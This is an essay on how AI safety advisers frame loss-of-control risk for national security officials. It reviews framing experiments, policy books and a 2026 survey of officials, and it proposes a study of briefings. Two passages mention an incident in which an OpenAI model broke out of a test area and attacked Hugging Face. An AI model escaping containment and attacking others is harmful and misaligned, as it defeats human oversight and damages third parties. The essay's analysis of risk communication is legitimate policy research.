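The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, accepts that AI poses real security risks and thinks governments will inevitably take more control of it. He worries about who will hold that control. Each alarming event gives officials a sensible reason to restrict something. They often overreach and then partly retreat, but they keep some of the new power. The export controls fit this pattern well, since they lasted less than three weeks but led Anthropic to promise the government earlier access to its models.

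Leicht expects secrecy to reinforce itself. Once the important information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions, and outsiders can't check whether that's true. The NSA could delay a model by taking longer over the tests, without ever formally blocking it.

This should trouble an AI safety adviser in particular. After an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, two independent groups, Redwood Research and METR, were given the job of investigating. Leicht thinks many people would feel much less safe if an ill-equipped intelligence agency did that job. He imagines safety researchers one day going to the White House to discuss a new model and finding "everyone's in the Situation Room". An adviser who gets the official's attention by describing AI as a security threat might lose the chance to speak to her again.

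His remedy is to divide the power among several institutions. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, Congress to pass a law soon, and independent evaluators to become better at testing than the NSA. He also supports protection for whistleblowers and an accident investigator like the one for American aviation. These are forecasts and proposals, and he admits that none of them would stop a determined government. But an adviser can usefully add such proposals to a warning, for example by asking for published results when asking the government to test AI models.

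Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are somewhat more hopeful about security policy. A government that makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies also keeps those models from terrorists. They conclude that much depends on which danger officials have in mind. Each country's precautions can protect the others if officials fear the technology, but officials who mainly fear losing a race may take more risks. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence faster. For an adviser who fears loss of control and has told officials that AI is a matter of national survival, that is close to the worst possible response.

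### Lower standards for military AI

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations use talk of an arms race and of "existential" risk to justify rushing AI into military systems that would fail ordinary safety standards.

Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the atomic bomb and later pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr also lived through an arms race, but he thought that society had to decide how much risk to accept, and that in a democracy experts should only measure it. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers have set no comparable limit through public debate. Developers have instead borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming"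 from safety engineering and loosened their meanings, a practice Khlaaf and Myers West call "safety revisionism". An enemy could then exploit the weaknesses of poorly tested systems, which would damage the security the policy was meant to protect.

The charge is stronger against talk of a race than against fear of losing control. The adviser's estimate of 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's annual risk would be a hundred times Starr's limit. Someone who believes that estimate has good reason to want Starr's standards applied to AI, but those standards are relaxed when the same person adds that America must develop it first.

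Khlaaf and Myers West could fairly reply that officials seldom hear one claim without the other. An official who hears about extinction for forty minutes may also conclude that today's models are safe enough for choosing targets, because the expert didn't mention any problem with them. A defence ministry may also treat caution itself as the threat. Earlier in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

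### Saying what the remedy would miss

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone writes that an adviser may look for policies that reduce the dangers of AI and also meet a government's other goals. The policies must "genuinely" meet those goals, so an adviser can't bring in a safety policy under false pretences. One of her examples is preparing for AI-related crises. A government should want to do this because of cyberattacks alone, and it would also help officials spot early signs of something worse.

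Her condition protects the official from adopting a policy that doesn't do what the adviser promised. Tighter laboratory security meets it, because it would hinder foreign spies. But the condition doesn't require the adviser to mention how little a policy might do about the danger the adviser fears most. The official could adopt a good defence against spies and believe she had also dealt with loss of control.

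Suppose she responds to Briefing A with a package of cyber testing and laboratory security. The adviser thinks it would cut the risk from an AI-assisted biological attack from 2% to 1%, and the risk from loss of control only from 10% to 9.5%. The total falls from 12 percentage points to 10.5. But her government, now convinced of AI's strategic importance, might also rush a national project that raises the risk from loss of control to 15%. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected total is about 11 points and the package is still worthwhile. If it is four in ten, the expected total is 12.7, which is worse than doing nothing. The package stops being worthwhile once the chance exceeds about 27%.

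If the official says, "Good, then the NSA can test for it," and an adviser with estimates like these nods, she will reasonably take the nod as agreement that the tests would deal with the danger. The adviser should tell her that they wouldn't, because this bears directly on her decision. Doing so doesn't make the adviser a campaigner. "That test measures hacking skill, and it won't show whether the system would let you switch it off" is a statement of fact, which a government evaluator can make as properly as anyone else.

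The duty has limits. Nobody could have been expected to foresee that a report from Amazon would lead to export controls, and an adviser who knows a lot about AI may know little about how a ministry spends its money. The official may also have good reasons for choosing the security package, and the decision is hers if she understands what it leaves out.

Candour about how little the package affects loss of control could also lead the listener to drop it, losing the protection against biological attack. The adviser can reduce that risk by recommending the package for what it does: "This is worth doing because of biological weapons, though it helps only a little with the danger I came to talk about."

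It is best to say this before she has settled on anything. Her agency may decide in secret, and an adviser without a security clearance might never learn what it decided.

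## Evidence on whether recasting a risk changes minds

An adviser who never learns what an official decided can't tell whether recasting the risk made a difference. Researchers can test this by randomly giving similar people different descriptions of a risk and comparing their answers. They have done this many times with climate change and a few times with AI, but almost always with members of the public.

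"Changing minds" can mean several things. After a briefing, an official might think loss of control is more likely, rank it above other dangers, understand its cause better, or sign a budget. A frame can achieve one of these without the others, so it matters what each researcher measured.

### Climate change in security language

Singh and Swanson (2017) tested something close to Briefing A in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*. In March 2015 they recruited 1,104 American adults through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to seven groups. One group read nothing. The other six read a paragraph that presented climate change as a threat to national security, a threat to human rights, or an environmental problem backed by strong science. Three of these six groups also saw the paragraph's official source, which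 was the Department of Defense for the security version. Everyone then rated the importance of climate policy from 0 to 10 and ranked it against five other issues, such as terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons.

Singh and Swanson analysed 1,053 usable responses and found no evidence that the frames changed how important people overall considered climate policy. Under the weighted-sum model, a security frame should appeal to people who can be persuaded to give defence more weight. But some frames led Republicans and others on the right to rate climate policy as less important, while Democrats sometimes rated it as more important. These patterns tended to be strongest when people saw the official source.

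The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Each group had about 150 people. If their ratings typically differed from the average by three points, which is a guess, the margin of error for a comparison between two groups would be

1.96 × 3 × √(1/150 + 1/150) ≈ 0.7 points

Singh and Swanson could easily have missed a frame that added half a point. The evidence that some frames backfired is even weaker, because only some of the people in each group were Republicans. With six versions of the frames and two measures of importance, there were also twelve comparisons for Republicans alone. At Singh and Swanson's 10% threshold, about one of the twelve would look significant by chance.

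Readers of the security paragraph learned that the armed forces were preparing and that the Defense Department would "keep pace with a changing climate", so they could reasonably have concluded that someone was already dealing with the problem. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that paragraph than against security language in general.

An earlier experiment gives another reason for caution. Myers and colleagues (2012) gave more than 1,100 Americans news articles that presented climate change as a risk to the environment, public health or national security, and asked how the articles made them feel. The health article was the most likely to make readers hopeful. The security article seemed to anger some readers who doubted or dismissed climate change, the group that security language is supposed to win over.

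Newspaper readers' anger is limited evidence of whether officials would change their minds. But an official who considers loss of control science fiction could react similarly if an outside adviser describes it in her agency's terms, because she may feel that the adviser is trying to manage her.

### Why a successful frame can fail in practice

In most framing experiments, people read one message and answer questions straight away. An official also hears from people who disagree with the adviser, perhaps including a sceptical member of staff soon after the meeting. McCright and colleagues tested the effect of presenting climate change as a health issue to Americans who also read a message denying that it is a problem. *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health* (Uppalapati, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the health frame did not reliably keep its benefit alongside the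 denial, especially among conservatives.

Some frames have little effect even without opposition. Bernauer and McGrath (2016) told people that cutting emissions would also help the economy, improve health or build stronger communities, and found that this did not affect their support for the cuts. People may not have cared about the extra benefits, or may not have believed in them.

Uppalapati and colleagues are more favourable overall. They reviewed 93 studies of the public from 2000 to 2023 and concluded that presenting climate change as a health issue can engage people effectively, though they also list several failures. In a study across China, Germany, India, the UK and the US, health and environmental frames both won more support for climate policies than frames about economics or migration. This counts against the view that experts must give up their own vocabulary, since many climate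 scientists would have talked about the environment anyway.

In one experiment in the review, whether recasting the risk appeared to work depended on which outcome the researchers measured. Levine and Kline described climate change to Americans as a risk to their own health. People became more concerned about climate change but less willing to sign a petition to end fossil fuel extraction. Levine and Kline suggested that thinking about their own vulnerability made people feel they had less to spare for politics.

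Hart and Feldman's research, also in the review, is closer to Briefing B. They found that American conservatives were more likely to support clean energy when the stated reason was to reduce air pollution rather than climate change. This is good evidence that substitution can win support for a policy. Substitution does little harm here, because burning less coal reduces both problems. But the result doesn't show that any conservatives became more worried about climate change, and they would have no new reason to support a climate policy that left the air just as dirty. The remedies overlap much less with AI, as Soares and Yudkowsky argue.

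The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes a much larger test than Singh and Swanson's. Stanford's Climate Cognition Lab tried 17 approaches on 31,324 US residents. In one, the lab asked people to write about patriotic reasons for protecting the environment. Positive messages did the most to encourage people to act together. A test of this size can detect effects that Singh and Swanson would have missed, but a message that brings somebody to a protest won't necessarily help an official compare two dangers.

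### Which dangers from AI move the public

Recent studies of AI messages seem at first to favour Briefing B. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans 15 questions each, and for each question people picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

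Trippenbach and colleagues think this appeal reflects a "security-oriented worldview". If so, people who think about security would rather hear about weapons than extinction, which is roughly what an adviser who gives Briefing B assumes about officials. This result would then be the best support for that assumption in any of the message tests, though voting for a president is very different from working in national security.

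However, this method doesn't show whether the messages changed anyone's mind, since a person might pick a message about jobs because they already agreed with it. It also forces people to rank the messages, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had been persuasive. And with only three messages on each theme, one unpopular message could drag down the average, as happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist accounted for the theme's whole negative score.

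Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The ranking fits these explanations but doesn't test them. They may also apply less to security officials, since those who plan for nuclear war have to think about mass death and about a kind of war nobody has fought.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a stronger test in March 2026. Its randomised trial, which was preregistered (the researchers recorded their plans in advance), measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14. The index compares the harms with one another, so this doesn't mean that 14% of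 people were willing to act. More than a quarter of the participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some actual behaviour as well as stated intentions.

A speaker can also combine several dangers in one message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 whose members registered their reactions to messages about AI risk. One sequence appealed to both men and women, conservative and liberal. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test area and attacked Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes.

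This resembles the gradual approach that Soares and Yudkowsky think there may be no time for, but unlike Briefing B, it does reach the catastrophe within a single message. Focus groups are too small to show whether people would have reacted just as well to a speaker who began with the catastrophe.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other dangers?

An adviser might also leave out loss of control for fear of distracting an official from dangers she could act on now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a similar fear in three preregistered experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks from AI, while others read five about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits. A control group read none.

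The headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests, and it did not recur in a later experiment with 4,800 people.

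An official can therefore probably hear about loss of control without losing interest in more familiar problems. The evidence is indirect, because the headlines about immediate harms did not concern the biological weapons she might be working on. A more useful finding for judging Briefing B would be whether hearing about a familiar danger makes people less worried about loss of control. The article concentrates on distraction in the other direction, but researchers could use the same design to test this, since one group read only about immediate harms.

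*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the views of an audience at Harvard changed after a talk followed by a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Estimates tended to rise most among people who had known least about the subject.

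Plain speaking apparently did not put this audience off. But these people were not typical, since they had chosen to attend and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more. There was also no comparison with a similar audience that heard a gentler talk. The result mainly shows that some people will change their estimates a lot after hearing the argument for about an hour, which is more like a briefing than reading five headlines is.

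### Mobilising the public and informing an official

Campaigners and advisers need different things from their listeners. A campaigner wants many people to care enough to act, and it may not matter much which harm persuaded them. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for message experiments in Britain and the US, states this goal in its title. Trippenbach and colleagues openly recommend campaigning about jobs and children, in the hope of creating public demand for rules that also reduce the gravest risks.

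An adviser needs one official to have an accurate picture of a risk. Suppose 30 out of 100 people sign a petition for AI regulation after reading about lost jobs, and only 10 out of 100 sign after reading about loss of control. A campaigner who wants signatures should write about jobs. But suppose researchers also ask both groups whether an AI system could resist being switched off without anyone directing it, and 60 of those who read about loss of control say yes, compared with 5 of those who read about jobs. The message about loss of control would then suit the adviser much better, because it gave more readers an accurate picture of that risk.

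Extinction may also be a poor subject for a petition because people can't see how their signature would help. An official has staff, a budget and some legal authority, so she might find the same danger much less paralysing. She might also be more cautious than a petitioner, since she could lose her job over a mistake. The experiments on the public can't show which difference matters more.

Signatures from politicians are an imperfect measure. ControlAI's briefings won many signatures, but an MP can sign a statement about extinction without being able to explain how an AI system might cause it.

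### What security professionals already believe

Advisers who expect an official to stop listening at the words "loss of control" are partly guessing at what she already believes. The best evidence on what officials believe is a survey in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of losing control at 10% or more. The survey covered 111 people, including former under secretaries and retired generals, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had served in the US government, and half of those had served for ten years or more.

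| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What are the top three threats from AI to US national security? | 72% included misuse by adversaries; 39% included people gradually ceding control to AI systems |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050? | 40% said at least 5%; 26% said at least 10% |
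| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said less than 1% |

The 33% is the median of the probabilities that respondents gave, so it doesn't measure how many of them expected the outcome. If everybody had answered 33%, the median would have been the same and nobody would have thought the outcome likely. Yet the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, says that 33% of respondents "expected that scenario to occur".

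The answers varied widely. About a quarter of respondents gave a probability of 75% or more, and another quarter gave 15% or less. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. This was true of some respondents but not of the group as a whole.

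Another much-quoted figure is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both of the questions behind this figure, so the 61% is about 34 people, less than a third of the whole sample. Many of the others were unsure what level of risk was acceptable.

The sample may also lean towards people who worry about AI. The institute recruited through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Of the participants, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form. Funding came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

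The institute sent 350 invitations, and 239 people did not complete the survey. Even if all of them would have put the chance of AI operating outside human control below 10%, the roughly 97 respondents who put it at 10% or more would still make up 28% of those invited. This minimum applies only to the institute's contacts and the people they suggested.

The 72% figure suggests that an official will bring up misuse first, but someone who ranks one danger first can still listen to a person who wants to talk about another. So for this group, the belief that officials won't listen to talk of loss of control looks more like a guess than a finding. The survey can't show how they would behave in a meeting, because nobody briefed them and their answers were confidential. Some may share the adviser's worry in private and dismiss it in front of colleagues.

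Respondents thought loss of control was much more likely than catastrophe. An official might put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050 at 3%. Even if every such catastrophe came from loss of control, she would have to think that fewer than one in ten losses of control would be that deadly. She may be picturing a system that escapes for a week and does some expensive damage.

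An adviser who spends the whole meeting persuading this official that people could lose control of AI would be telling her something she already believes. She needs to hear why people might be unable to regain control, and what could happen then. If she thinks the adviser is wrong about that, they have at least found where they disagree.

Some of the respondents' written comments could also help advisers choose their words. Several respondents rejected artificial general intelligence as a basis for policy, and one thought companies manipulated the definition to attract investment. An adviser can avoid that argument by describing what a system might do without using the term. Respondents also complained that the government had no process for turning a warning sign into a decision. An official who already takes the danger seriously may mostly want to know who is responsible for acting.

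The survey closed shortly before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Officials may have become more worried since then, even if no adviser has spoken to them. Any later study would have to separate the effect of a briefing from the effect of the news.

### The missing experiment

Researchers have run few experiments on people in office. Purtle and colleagues (2022) emailed research on behavioural health to US state legislators and varied whether the materials included economic evidence and data from the legislator's own state. The effects differed between Democrats and Republicans, so the same tailoring may not suit every politician. But the researchers measured whether legislators engaged with the materials, not whether they understood the research or changed a policy.

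Some evidence also comes from real decisions. Singh and Swanson cite research by Kamradt-Scott and McInnes, who found that politicians paid more attention to influenza and changed policy after health practitioners and elected officials presented it as a security threat. This offers some support for using security language, but it is hard to know how much of the response was due to the virus itself, because nobody can rerun the outbreak without that language.

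No published experiment has randomly assigned national security officials to different briefings about the dangers of AI and compared what they believed and did afterwards. Settling the dispute would require such an experiment, with three groups. One would hear about loss of control in plain language, as Soares recommends. Another would hear about the same danger, with the same probability, in security terms. The third would hear only about an AI-assisted biological attack. The same people would give all three briefings, which would be equally long.

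Afterwards, the researchers would ask each official which danger was greater, what would cause it, how likely it was and which programme she would fund. They would ask again a few weeks later, when her colleagues would have had time to argue with her. Finally, they would tell the officials in the third group that the adviser was more worried about loss of control, and ask whether they would invite that adviser back. This question would test Soares's claim that advisers lose credibility through substitution.

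The main obstacle is finding enough officials. The earlier guesses were that 60% of officials would fund DNA screening after Briefing B and 40% would fund AI monitoring after a blunt briefing. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 97 officials for each briefing, or 291 for all three. The Institute for Security and Technology received 111 completed surveys from 350 invitations. At that rate, getting 291 responses would take more than 900 invitations. If the true difference were only ten percentage points, researchers would need nearly 400 officials for each briefing.

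This would be difficult but not unrealistic. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the survey, said at its launch that her organisation had found these people "very difficult to reach in the past". Yet 111 of them completed a questionnaire designed to take 30 to 50 minutes, about as long as a briefing. Researchers could start more easily with written briefings, or with officers studying at military colleges, then check the results with a smaller number of senior officials.

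An adviser can collect a little of this evidence by asking the official, near the end of a meeting, how she would explain the risk to her deputy.
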